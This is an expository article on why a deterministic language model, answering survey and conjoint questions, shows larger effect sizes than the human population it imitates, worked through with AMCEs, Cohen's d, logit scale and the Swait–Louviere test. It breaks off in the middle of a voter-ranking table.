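# Why one deterministic agent looks more extreme than the population it imitates

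## One model's answers and a population's answers

Researchers have given large language models the same questionnaires as people, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and shopping choices. Some wanted to find out what values the models bring to a decision, while others wanted to see whether a model could stand in for human respondents. The models sometimes favor the same answers as people, but more strongly. Part of this difference may arise because the studies compare a single agent with a population.

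Suppose 65 of 100 people in a survey choose option A and 35 choose option B, while a model asked the same question 100 times chooses A every time. On a bar chart, the model looks far more extreme than the people, with 100% for A against their 65%. But if each of the 65 people who chose A would choose it again whenever asked, any one of them would also answer A 100 times out of 100. The model is then more extreme than the population average but no more extreme than most of its members.

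The row of As also doesn't show how strongly the model favours A, since a very faint preference can decide the same question the same way every time. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a candidate's handedness. Suppose right-handed voters slightly prefer right-handed candidates. Most voters are right-handed, so a right-handed candidate would beat an otherwise identical left-handed one by a landslide. Real candidates differ in things that matter far more to voters, so handedness changes almost no votes in real elections. Extremity here means a stronger preference than people have, shown by a willingness to give up more for the preferred thing. To find it in the model, someone would have to make A worse or more expensive and see at what point the model switches to B.

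### Distributions, temperature and training

A response distribution is the share of answers each option receives. The people's is 65/35, and the model's, over its repeated answers, is 100/0. The modal answer is the most common one, which here is A for both. A deterministic agent gives the same answer each time it faces the same question. It is majority-following if that answer is always the option most people choose, however narrow the majority. An agent that chose B all 100 times would be just as deterministic, but it would follow the minority.

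Questions with many possible answers show the pattern too. For 20 categories such as "a fruit", *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 language models with the first answers that US undergraduates gave around 2004. The comparison is loose because the students were listing as many examples as they could, while each model gave a single word. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Orange made up 14% of the students' fruits but only 3 of the models' 828 answers. Since 92% of the models' answers matched one that some student had given, the models mostly drew on the same answers as the students but concentrated on fewer of them.

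A model can repeat an answer because of the sampling temperature or because it assigns that answer a very high probability. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then draws from those probabilities. Sampling temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. A high temperature makes unlikely answers more common, while a temperature of zero produces the most probable answer every time, or very nearly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A model that gives A a probability of 65% will still produce 100 As in a row at a temperature of zero. At 1.0 it would essentially never do so, and 100 As in a row become likely only when the probability of A is around 99% or higher.

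Those probabilities depend on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor (the base model) into an assistant using examples, human preferences or rewards. A base model learns to predict what people write, including how much it varies. People who rate an assistant's replies pick the reply they would like to receive, which may not be the one they would give. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* that training on such ratings preserves the human response distribution only under a restrictive condition, and they found no consistent evidence that real human preferences meet it.

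### Effects on choices

Most choice studies report an effect size, which is how much a change in the question or the options shifts the answers. The usual one is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto proposed it in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* for conjoint experiments, in which a respondent sees two profiles side by side and picks one. In one of their experiments, 311 people each saw six pairs of invented presidential candidates and picked one candidate from each pair. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' religion, income, age and five other attributes.

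The AMCE is the average change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one of its attributes changes. To calculate the AMCE of a candidate being rich rather than poor, we compare the probability that voters choose a rich candidate over a particular opponent with the probability that they choose an otherwise identical poor candidate over the same opponent. We then average this difference over every combination of other attributes and opponents. If rich candidates win 55% of these contests and otherwise identical poor candidates win 45%, the AMCE of being rich is 0.10, or ten percentage points.

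Bansak and colleagues warn against two misreadings. The 55% is not the chance that a rich candidate beats a poor one, because the opponent may also be rich. And a positive AMCE does not prove that most voters prefer rich candidates, because the average combines how many people lean each way with how often the attribute decides their choice. A minority that always chooses the rich candidate can outweigh a majority that prefers the poor one but rarely decides on income.

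*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports a much-cited set of AMCEs from an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Across 39.61 million decisions, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. When the choice is between a young group and an old group, this means players spared the young roughly 75 times out of 100. An agent that spared the young every time would have an AMCE of 1.

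### Two populations behind one split

A population of 100 people can split 65/35 between A and B in two ways. In a divided population, 65 people always choose A and 35 always choose B. In a wavering population, each person chooses A 65% of the time.

One survey cannot separate them. Pick anybody at random from the divided population and the chance of hearing A is 65%; pick anybody from the wavering population and it is also 65%. A bigger sample would not help, because single answers from a million strangers carry the same ambiguity. What does help is asking the same people again. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who’s to Blame for Survey Instability*, give the arithmetic: someone who chooses A with probability *p*, independently each time, changes their answer with probability

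2*p*(1 − *p*).

In the divided population, every *p* is 0 or 1 and nobody changes their answer. In the wavering population, *p* is 0.65 for everyone and 45.5% change their answer.

Real respondents fall in between. Across 53 surveys in which people answered the same two-option question twice, Jenke and King found that an average of 23.0% gave different answers, about half of what a wavering population with a 65/35 split would produce. The true figure would be higher if people were repeating answers they remembered, but they seem not to notice the repetition, even though usually only a few other questions separated the two askings. When Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues used this design with 9,472 respondents in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026), none reported seeing a repeated question.

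*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a split close to 65/35 in a study of kidney allocation. In its larger experiment, 82 people recruited online chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared twice per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one pair, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and Patient B 20, but B had waited longer and would be able to work more hours afterwards. Patient A received 63.2% of the choices. If everyone had wavered with the same odds, each person would have made their own more frequent choice about 64% of the time. If no one had ever changed their answer, that figure would have been 100%. The actual average was 85.8%, though it varied a lot between people. For pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, it was above 99%. So most of the disagreement over this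 pair seems to be between people, with a fair amount of individual wavering mixed in.

How to interpret the wavering is less settled. Clayton and colleagues treat it as error, assuming that each person has a fixed preference and sometimes reports the wrong one. In their replications of eight published conjoint studies, people repeated their choice 77% of the time on average, which implies an error in about 13% of answers. Under that assumption, a 65/35 split in answers comes from a 70/30 split in preferences. Of every 100 people, the 70 who prefer A choose it 87% of the time, and the other 30 choose it 13% of the time. The same errors would shrink a human AMCE to about 73% of its size without them, even before any comparison with a model's AMCE.

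Jenke and King think that much of the variation comes from how people decide, and some experiments support them. In one, respondents learned only that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and Candidate B a one in four chance. They then cast one vote for each of four offices. Voting for A each time gives the best chance of being right, 75% per vote. Yet 45% of respondents mixed their votes, and the average across eight experiments of this kind was 50.5%. A respondent who votes for A three-quarters of the time, at random, picks the better candidate only 62.5% of the time.

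A deterministic agent told the same odds would cast all four votes for A. Its response distribution would be 100/0 and the vote-mixer's 75/25, although both had the same information and the same reason to favour A. They differ in choice consistency, which is how reliably an agent picks the option it values more. People may well behave differently when the stakes are higher than in a survey, but researchers mostly compare models with survey data.

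Running one model 100 times is more like asking one person the same question 100 times than asking 100 people once. The 35 human B answers can reflect both disagreement between people and inconsistency within each person. The model's answers can vary only through inconsistency, and at a temperature of zero there is very little of it.

### Matching the shares or matching the usual answer

A model can agree with a population in two senses. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, describes distributional alignment as a match between a model's output distribution and a reference distribution, in this case the human one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) similarly defines a "distributionally pluralistic" model as one that is as likely to give each response as the reference population is. Modal alignment requires only that the model's usual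 answer be the population's most common answer.

In the opening case the model is perfect on modal alignment. For distributional alignment a common yardstick is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The model is 0.35 too high on A and 0.35 too low on B, so the distance is

½ × (|1.00 − 0.65| + |0.00 − 0.35|) = 0.35.

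An agent restricted to one answer cannot do better than that on this question. Always choosing B would put it at 0.65.

Taubenfeld and colleagues use the term "directional alignment" for leaning to the same side as most people. They point out that a model with the human distribution must have directional alignment, but a model can have it and still be far from the human distribution. A model that chose A 45% of the time would be only 0.20 from the human distribution, closer than the deterministic agent, but it would usually give the answer that most people rejected. A pollster who needs the shares might still prefer it to the deterministic agent, though someone who wants the majority's answer to a single question would not.

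The deterministic agent is a reasonable simplification of a real model. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 20 answers from each of 25 models on each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. Even on dilemmas where ten human judges divided about evenly, a model chose the same action in more than 91% of its answers, on average.

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) gave four models up to 50,000 self-driving car dilemmas each and compared their average marginal component effects (AMCEs) with the worldwide human averages. GPT-4 favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers, as people do, but by wider margins. Takemoto suggested that models may tend towards "more uncompromising decisions". Perhaps GPT-4 would sacrifice more than people would to save a human rather than a pet, or perhaps it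 holds an ordinary human preference and applies it with fewer mistakes. The margin might also be wider only because GPT-4 is one respondent, while the human figure averages over millions of people who disagree with each other. A larger AMCE therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's preferences are stronger than people's.

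## How following the majority produces larger effects

How large a margin could come from majority-following alone is a matter of arithmetic. Take a choice between two flats that are identical except that one has a balcony. A share *p* of people prefer the balcony, and everyone chooses what they prefer. A flat then receives *p* of the choices if it is the one with the balcony and 1 − *p* if it is the one without. The effect of the balcony is the difference:

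*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

A majority-following agent always chooses the balcony when *p* is above one half. Its effect is 1 − 0 = 1, whether the majority is 51% or 95%.

| Share of people preferring the balcony | Effect among people | Effect for the majority-follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

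The gap between the model's effect and the human one is 2(1 − *p*), twice the minority's share, so it is largest where people are most divided. When 95% of people agree, a researcher would hardly notice that a model always sides with the majority. At 51%, the model's effect is fifty times the human one. If two people in every hundred then changed their minds and the balcony fell to 49%, the human effect would go from 0.02 to −0.02, while the majority-follower's would go from 1 to −1. A researcher who ranked attributes by how far the model overshoots people would find the contested ones at the top, and might conclude that the model has strong views on controversial matters.

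Human error adds a little to the gap. At the error rate Clayton and colleagues estimated, the human effect of 0.30 at 65/35 would be about 0.41 without errors. Errors would then account for about 0.11 of the 0.70 gap, and disagreement between people for the other 0.59.

### Why some effects stop at 0.50

The two flats above always differ in whether they have a balcony. In most conjoint experiments the researcher draws each option's attributes separately, so half the time both flats have a balcony or neither does. The usual AMCE, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), includes those pairs.

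Clayton and colleagues call this the profile-level AMCE, and distinguish it from a choice-level AMCE, which compares two specified pairings. The 2*p* − 1 above is a choice-level effect: it compares "balcony against none" with "none against balcony". To get the profile-level effect, suppose a flat with a balcony meets a random rival. Half the time the rival has no balcony and the flat wins a share *p* of the choices. The rest of the time the rival has one too, and the flat wins half. A flat without a balcony wins 1 − *p* against a rival that has one and half against a rival that doesn't. The difference is

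(½*p* + ¼) − (½(1 − *p*) + ¼) = *p* − ½,

which is exactly half of 2*p* − 1. A majority-follower scores 0.50 on this scale, and nobody can score more. Ganter, in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, proves the general limit: if an attribute has *L* equally likely levels, its AMCE cannot exceed 1 − 1/*L*. That is 0.50 for a yes/no attribute and 0.80 for one with five levels.

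Changing the scale doesn't change the ratio between model and people, but the scale matters when the two figures come from different studies. The Moral Machine's 0.49 for sparing the young is on the scale that runs to 1. All 170 average marginal component effects (AMCEs) that Clayton and colleagues re-estimated are profile-level.

Typical human effects are small on that scale. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha et al., 2026) cites a review of 15 highly cited forced-choice experiments in which the median AMCE was 0.05. If a single yes/no attribute decided the choice, 0.05 would mean a 55/45 split, and an agent that always followed the majority would show an effect ten times as large. Real experiments vary several attributes at once, so the multiple is less predictable.

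### When majority-following hides an effect

Many survey experiments change the question but keep the same answer options. Suppose 65% of people support a new tram line, and 55% support it when the question mentions the cost. The effect on people is ten percentage points, but a majority-follower supports the line both times, so its effect is zero. If mentioning the cost had instead lowered support from 52% to 48%, the majority-follower would have switched from supporting the line to opposing it. Its effect would have been 100 points, compared with four for people.

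These errors can cancel over many questions. If the starting shares are spread evenly between 0 and 90%, and a change of wording adds ten points to each, one share in nine crosses 50%. The majority-follower's average effect is then 0.11, compared with 0.10 for people. Its average effect is too large when the starting shares cluster near 50% and too small when they cluster near the extremes.

This cancelling cannot happen in a forced choice between two flats that differ in only one attribute, such as a balcony. Moving the balcony from one flat to the other changes the share of people who choose the first flat from *p* to 1 − *p*. These shares lie on opposite sides of one half unless *p* is exactly one half, so an agent that follows the majority switches its choice every time the balcony moves. This is the largest effect the scale allows, however small the majority.

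### Two attributes and the same tastes

With several attributes, the options people like most on one count may be worse on another. Let the flats differ in two ways, a balcony and a parking space, and let the researcher toss a coin for each in each flat. A flat scores 1 point for a balcony and 0.5 for parking. People choose by a logit rule: if one flat leads the other by Δ points, the chance that a person picks it is

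1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−Δ</sup>).

Under the logit rule, people choose a flat 50% of the time when its lead in score is 0 and 73% of the time when its lead is 1. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) uses the same rule but multiplies the lead by a number λ. At λ = 0, every choice is a coin toss. As λ grows without limit, the probability of choosing a flat goes to 1 for any positive lead and to 0 for any negative one, and it stays at one half for a tie. An agent at this limit has the same weights as the people but no noise. It also follows the majority, because under the logit rule more than half of people pick the flat with the higher score.

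We find the balcony's effect by comparing a flat that has a balcony with a rival that doesn't, in each possible case for parking. We find the effect of parking the same way, with the attributes swapped.

| Only this flat has | The other attribute | How often | Lead | People pick it | Noiseless agent picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a balcony | only the rival has parking | ¼ | 0.5 | 62.2% | 100% |
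| a balcony | parking is equal | ½ | 1.0 | 73.1% | 100% |
| a balcony | this flat also has parking | ¼ | 1.5 | 81.8% | 100% |
| parking | only the rival has a balcony | ¼ | −0.5 | 37.8% | 0% |
| parking | balconies are equal | ½ | 0.5 | 62.2% | 100% |
| parking | this flat also has a balcony | ¼ | 1.5 | 81.8% | 100% |

Weighted by these frequencies, people's choices average 72.6% for the flat with the balcony and 61.0% for the flat with parking, compared with 100% and 75% for the agent. Subtracting one half from each share (*p* − ½) gives profile-level AMCEs of about 0.23 and 0.11 for people and 0.50 and 0.25 for the agent. Although both value a balcony exactly twice as much as a parking space, the agent's effects are slightly more than double the human ones.

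The people's effects would also rise if they became more consistent without changing their tastes. Doubling λ raises them to 0.36 and 0.17. Doubling both weights would do the same, so a pair of AMCEs alone cannot separate strength of preference from consistency.

If parking is nearly as important as the balcony, with a weight of 0.9, the agent still chooses the flat with a balcony whenever only one has it, and considers parking only when both flats have a balcony or neither does. Its choices are the same as before, and would also be the same if parking were worth almost nothing.

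| Weight of parking (balcony = 1) | People: balcony | People: parking | Agent: balcony | Agent: parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The agent's effects depend only on which weight is larger. At 0.9 the agent makes the balcony look twice as important as parking, though people care about them almost equally. This error is a concern when a study finds that a model has a clear first priority where people weigh things more evenly. At 0.01 the agent instead understates the difference, because people almost ignore parking and the agent's effect for it is over a hundred times theirs.

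If the candidates varied on only one other yes/no attribute, handedness would thus have an AMCE near zero among people and 0.25 for a noiseless agent. The agent's effect shrinks with more attributes, because a trivial preference matters only when everything else balances. With eight yes/no attributes, the other seven are all equal in one pair out of 128, so the trivial one has an effect of about 0.004 if unequal attributes never cancel out exactly.

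Noisy answers can carry information that deterministic ones lose. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with two stock-market experts, Mia and John, who each privately receive either a very bad or a mildly bad sign about a stock. Mia is perfectly rational and says "sell" in both cases. John is noisier and says "buy" less than 1% of the time after a very bad sign, but about 27% of the time after a mildly bad one. Alone, John earns 0.43 on average and Mia earns 0.50. But a team of Johns earns 0.51 when their advice is combined optimally, while a team of Mias still earns 0.50. Several mildly bad signs together can mean that the stock is more likely to rise than fall, and only the Johns' occasional "buys" reveal that the signs were mild.

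### Majorities that point the other way

The people in the flat example all have the same weights. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that when people want different things, an AMCE can be positive for a feature that most of them dislike. An agent that follows the majority can then show an effect with the opposite sign from the human one.

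Suppose 40% of renters own a pet. They care above all that the building allows pets, and look at the distance to the station only if the flats are equal on that. The other 60% care above all about being near the station, and would slightly rather live in a building without pets. Nobody makes mistakes. Put a flat that allows pets against one that doesn't:

- In a quarter of pairs only the pet-friendly flat is near the station, and everyone picks it.
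- In half of pairs the flats are equally near, and the 40% with pets pick it.
- In the last quarter only the rival is near the station, and again the 40% with pets pick it.

The pet-friendly flat gets 55% of the choices on average, so allowing pets has a human AMCE of +0.05. The majority-following model picks that flat only in the quarter of pairs where everyone does, so its AMCE is −0.25. The model matches the majority in every pair, but a researcher comparing the two AMCEs might conclude that it reverses people's preference for pet-friendly buildings.

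### Effects measured against the spread of answers

Unlike AMCEs, some common measures have no upper limit. One is Cohen's *d*, which researchers often report to compare studies that use different scales. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers within the groups. If a model's answers hardly vary within each group, the divisor is tiny and *d* is huge, even when the model reproduces the difference between the averages exactly.

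Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100. Those who have read an argument for it give 55 on average, those who haven't give 50, and the standard deviation in each group is 20. Then *d* is 5/20 = 0.25, which researchers usually call a small effect. The table shows how *d* grows when a model reproduces both averages exactly but its answers vary less. The last column is the *t* statistic with 100 answers per group. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when *t* is above about 2.

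| Standard deviation | Difference in averages | Cohen's *d* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (people) | 5 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 50 | 354 |
| 0 | 5 | undefined | undefined |

Although the averages are the same, the human difference is not statistically significant, while the model's is highly significant. This may help explain a result that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites from the literature. In a comparison covering 156 experiments, models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Models could also produce significant results by exaggerating the averages, so we can't tell from the count how much their narrower spread contributed.

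The case in the bottom row of the table has occurred in practice. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) describes an attempt to replicate 14 psychology studies with an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family. In six of the studies, the model gave the same answer in every or nearly every run, so the planned analysis was impossible.

The two effect sizes are hard to compare partly because their standard deviations measure different things. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compared ratings of how formal and careful the writers of tweets seemed. The human ratings came from people with different backgrounds, while the model's ratings came from prompting it several times. Dividing the human difference by the spread between people, and the model's by the spread between its own repeated answers, puts the two effects in different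 units. A researcher can avoid this by dividing both differences by the human standard deviation, which makes both effects 0.25 in the policy example.

Running the model more often makes the significance test worse, because extra runs raise the test's scores without adding respondents. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) ran each prompt through a model 190 times and treated every run as a separate participant. The *F* scores, which compare the variation an effect produces with the variation left over within groups, were far higher than in the original human study. Yet each interaction tested accounted for only a very small share of the total variation. Both results are possible because the total includes variation from other factors, while the leftover variation was very low.

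Low spread raises *d* only if the gap between women's and men's averages does not shrink as much. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) reports the standard deviation within each sex of models' scores for Emotionality, a personality trait scored from 1 to 5. DeepSeek's was 0.195 in English and 0.397 in Japanese, so a gap of 0.2 points would give a *d* of about 1.0 in English and 0.5 in Japanese. But a model that uses only a narrow part of the scale may also bring the two averages closer together. Gemini had fairly low spread, yet its *d* was lower than Claude's and GPT's. Its gap in raw points was also smaller than theirs, so spread alone does not explain the ordering.

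A related measure, *d<sub>z</sub>*, suits experiments in which the same respondent answers twice. It divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. A change that moves every respondent by about 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a *d<sub>z</sub>* of 10, while one that moves them by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10, has a *d<sub>z</sub>* of only 0.5. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which altered the profiles of simulated respondents one trait at a time, found that *d<sub>z</sub>* ranked the traits differently from the shift alone because it "rewards uniform reactions". A trait can therefore rank first on *d<sub>z</sub>* even if it only moves the answers slightly.

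### Three imitators of one population

Whether an agent exaggerates when it imitates people also depends on how it turns the share of people who gave each answer into its own answers. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) raises the possibility of treating a language model as a single representative agent that follows the majority by giving the most common human answers. Another agent could draw each answer at random in proportion to the human shares, and a panel of deterministic agents could disagree with each other as people do.

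This comparison uses the divided population from earlier, in which 65 people always choose A and 35 always choose B. It adds another question, with options C and D, on which everyone who chooses A picks C and everyone who chooses B picks D. The panel has 65 agents that always answer A and C, and 35 that always answer B and D.

| | People | Majority-follower | Proportional agent | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
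| Most common answers | A, C | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| Share choosing A | 65% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| Effect, 2*p* − 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation (A = 1, B = 0) | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Same answer when asked again | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 100% |
| Choosing both B and D | 35% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Choosing A with D, or B with C | 0% | 0% | 45.5% | 0% |

The majority-follower gets the usual answers right and answers repeated questions as consistently as people do, but it misses everything that depends on the minority. The proportional agent has the correct shares, effect and spread, so it would pass a test based on any one question. But it draws a new answer each time, so nearly half of its answer sheets combine choices that no person combined. It also changes its answer on 45.5% of repeated questions, while nobody in the population does.

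The panel matches every row because no one in the population ever wavers. If everyone had wavered with the same 65/35 odds, independently on each question, the proportional agent would have matched every row and the panel would have been too consistent. Real respondents waver somewhat, so a panel whose members occasionally err would be closer to them than either the unwavering panel or the proportional agent.

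An agent that follows the majority guesses individual answers better than one that reproduces the population's shares. For a person picked at random from the population divided 65% to 35%, the majority-follower is right 65% of the time. The proportional agent is right when its answer happens to match the person's, which has a probability of 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%. An organisation that wants the best guess about each individual therefore has a reason to follow the majority, even though its totals will be wrong.

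*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) found this trade-off in American voter records. A commercial vendor estimates the probability that each voter belongs to each of several racial and ethnic groups, then labels the voter with the most likely one. Among 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race, 84.4% of these labels were correct, but the vendor labeled 28.2% fewer voters African American than had identified themselves that way. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and always picking the most likely group accounted for the other 11.9.

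Drawing each label in proportion to its probability removed those 11.9 points, but accuracy fell to 77.6%. The researchers then assigned all the labels together, so that the totals matched the probabilities and as many voters as possible kept their most likely label. This corrected the totals just as well and kept accuracy at 84.1%. They also prove that when the probabilities are as good as the data allow, joint assignment can beat any rule that labels voters one by one on a combined measure of accuracy and totals, unless that measure counts only accuracy. Setting the panel members' answers jointly has a similar benefit, with 35 members holding the minority view and keeping it from one question to the next.

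In their theory, the overcount also depends on how much information the imitator has about the individuals. If it has only the overall shares, picking the likeliest answer overcounts the majority by 1 − *p*, which is 35 points in the 65/35 example. If it can identify everyone in the minority, there is no overcount. In between, if the imitator's probabilities are right on average, the overcount is at most the average probability it gives to wrong answers.

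A little information about each item may barely reduce the exaggeration. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) works through a case in which three-quarters of items belong to one class and the available clues separate the classes only weakly. By the paper's formula, the most accurate possible classifier assigns about 99% of items to the majority class. Any correction that moved this share toward the true 75% would make the classifier less accurate.

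A panel also has to keep its members' answers separate. Averaging them for each question would replace 65 As and 35 Bs with one intermediate value, leaving no spread and no record of who disagreed. *Plausible but Not Valid* gives an example with 37 language models, scored on how similar their answers were to human questionnaire data. The median model scored 0.71, but the average of all the models' answers scored 0.56, lower than any single model, because averaging removed the variation between respondents.

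## Telling stronger preferences from more consistent choices

A model that always picks the flat with the balcony may want a balcony more than people do, or it may want one exactly as much and make fewer mistakes. The logit rule from the flat example has a number for each possibility. If two flats differ only in the balcony, the chance of picking the one that has it is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−λ*w*</sup>).

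Here *w* is the taste weight, the number of points a balcony adds to a flat's score. λ is choice consistency, which choice modellers call the scale parameter.

### Weight times consistency

A researcher who sees only the choices can work out the product λ*w* but neither number separately. If 73% of people pick the balcony, the product is about 1, which could mean a weight of 1 with a consistency of 1 or a weight of 10 with a consistency of 0.1. Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that a change in either number can offset a change in the other. Software usually sets λ to 1 and reports the product as the balcony's coefficient. Davis, Burton and Kragt show in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* that reported coefficients vary with arbitrary decisions like this, and they give examples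 of papers that misread the coefficients.

*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* describes a task in which taste plays almost no part. One person looked at two coloured boxes on a screen, thousands of times, and tried to click the redder one. In the first experiment the boxes differed by up to 60 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and 9% of the clicks were wrong, mostly when the colours were close. The coefficient on redness here depends on how well the person can tell the colours apart, so someone with sharper eyes would have a larger coefficient without having a stronger preference for the redder box.

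For a whole population, λ reflects more than slips. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, describe scale as the influence of the factors in the model relative to those the researcher left out. When a researcher fits one logit to everybody's answers, disagreement between people is one of those omitted factors. The divided and wavering populations from earlier, which both split 65/35, therefore get the same coefficient, 0.62.

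More elaborate models let each person have their own weights, and *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets each person have their own λ as well. Hess and Train deny that this separates stronger preferences from more consistent choices. In one of their examples, people who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also respond strongly to cheap financing. Both coefficients are then large for the same people, as they would be if those people were merely more consistent. The objection concerns unexplained differences between individuals, so it has less force when the researcher knows in advance which answers came from people and which from a language model.

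### Comparing two groups

Swait and Louviere pointed out in 1993 that two groups can have different coefficients when only their consistency differs, and they devised a test in two steps. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, set it out in detail:

1. Fit a logit to each group separately. Then fit one logit to both groups, with the same weights for everyone but a single number μ that multiplies all the weights of the second group. If the joint version fits much worse, the groups have different tastes and the test stops there.
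2. Otherwise, fit the joint version again with μ fixed at 1. If the fit now gets much worse, the groups share the same tastes but differ in consistency.

The measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the choices people made. The test statistic is twice the drop in log-likelihood. With two attributes, the fit at either step counts as "much worse" if the statistic is above 3.84, by the usual 5% standard.

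Suppose 100 people choose between two flats that differ only in the balcony, then between two that differ only in parking. Two language models answer each question 100 times.

| | Chose the balcony | Chose parking | Balcony coefficient | Parking coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 62% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Model 1 | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | 0.99 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 62% | 1.99 | 0.49 |

Model 1's coefficients on both attributes are twice the human ones. Its test statistic is almost zero at the first step and 10.1 at the second, so the test correctly indicates that the model has the same tastes as humans but is about twice as consistent.

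Model 2 ought to fail the first step, because no single multiplier turns the human coefficients into its own. But with only 100 answers to each question, the statistic is 1.0, well under the limit. The second step then gives 6.3, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that Model 2 has human tastes and chooses more consistently. With 1,000 answers to each question and the same percentages, the first statistic would be about 10, and the test would detect the difference. With a small sample, passing the first step is therefore weak evidence of shared tastes.

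Studies have differed on whether data from two groups could be combined. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* compared respondents in South Africa and Zimbabwe. The first step gave a statistic of 44.47, so the researchers could not test for a difference in scale and analysed the countries separately. Saloniki, Malley and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences*, could combine 500 interviews with 1,001 online responses if they allowed the two sets to differ in scale.

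When tastes differ, researchers can estimate relative consistency only by assuming that something is the same in both groups. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* compared Scotland and Sweden by assuming that people in both countries gave equal weight to the purpose of the research. For Model 2, the result depends entirely on which attribute we assume has equal weight for people and the model, because either choice fits every answer perfectly. If it is parking, the model is as consistent as people and gives balconies twice as much weight. If it is balconies, the model is twice as consistent and gives parking half as much weight.

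The Scottish and Swedish study used an attribute whose coefficients did not differ significantly before any adjustment for scale. That rule favours the conclusion that the groups are equally consistent. For Model 2, the rule would select parking.

### Agents that make no mistakes

If a model picks the balcony 100 times out of 100, its coefficient has no finite estimate. A coefficient of 5 gives those 100 choices a probability of 51%, and a coefficient of 10 gives them 99.5%. Larger coefficients always fit slightly better, so the estimate grows until the software stops or reports an error. Some analysts add a penalty for large coefficients, but then the size of the penalty determines the estimate.

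The model's 100 balcony choices in a row set a lower limit on its coefficient. At a coefficient of 3.5, such a run has only a 5% chance, so the true figure is probably higher. The human coefficient is about 1, so the model must have a stronger taste for balconies, greater consistency, or both. Asking the same question another thousand times would raise the limit without showing which explanation is right.

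Adding parking to the experiment doesn't help much, because a noiseless agent that puts the balcony first makes the same choices whether parking is worth 0.9 points or 0.01, as the flat example showed. The Swait–Louviere test needs finite coefficients, and there are none here. A researcher can learn more about such an agent only by finding questions on which it changes its answer.

### The dispute over what an AMCE means

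An average marginal component effect (AMCE) stays finite even for a noiseless agent, but political scientists disagree about what it tells them. Abramson and colleagues make their case with five voters and four candidates, an example that Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, reprints. The voters rank the candidates like this:

| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
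| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Within each party, three of the five voters prefer the man. Now let every candidate run against every other:

| Contest | Votes | Majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Republican man v Republican woman | 3–2 | Republican man |
| Republican man v Democratic woman | 3–2 | Republican man |
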